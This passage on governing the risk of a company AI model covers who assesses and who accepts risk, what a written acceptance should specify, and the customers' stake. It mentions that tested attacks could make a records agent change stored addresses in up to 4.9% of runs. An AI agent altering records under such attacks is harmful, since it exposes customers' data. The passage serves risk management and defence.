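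For the company assistant, the developers would describe the risk and the assessor would check that description. The assessor shouldn't also accept the risk, because anyone who has approved a system has a reason to play down later evidence against it. The head of customer service is a better choice, because that person's department benefits from the assistant, can pay for repairs and can switch it off. The board should decide whether to accept the risk of harms that could ruin the company, such as the £500,000 payment.

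The written acceptance should be specific enough for someone to tell later whether it still applies. It might state that attacks like those tested could change a stored address in up to 4.9% of runs, and that staff can restore the address but can't recall emails already sent to it. It would also list the assumptions about suppliers, and it would expire after six months or after any change that requires a retest.

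A manager can accept losses on the company's behalf, but customers bear much of the harm when their records leak, and they haven't agreed to that risk. A manager's signature also doesn't remove the company's duty under EU law to protect personal data. If 4.9% is too high for such a harm, the company can have staff confirm every change of address, or stop the records agent from changing addresses.
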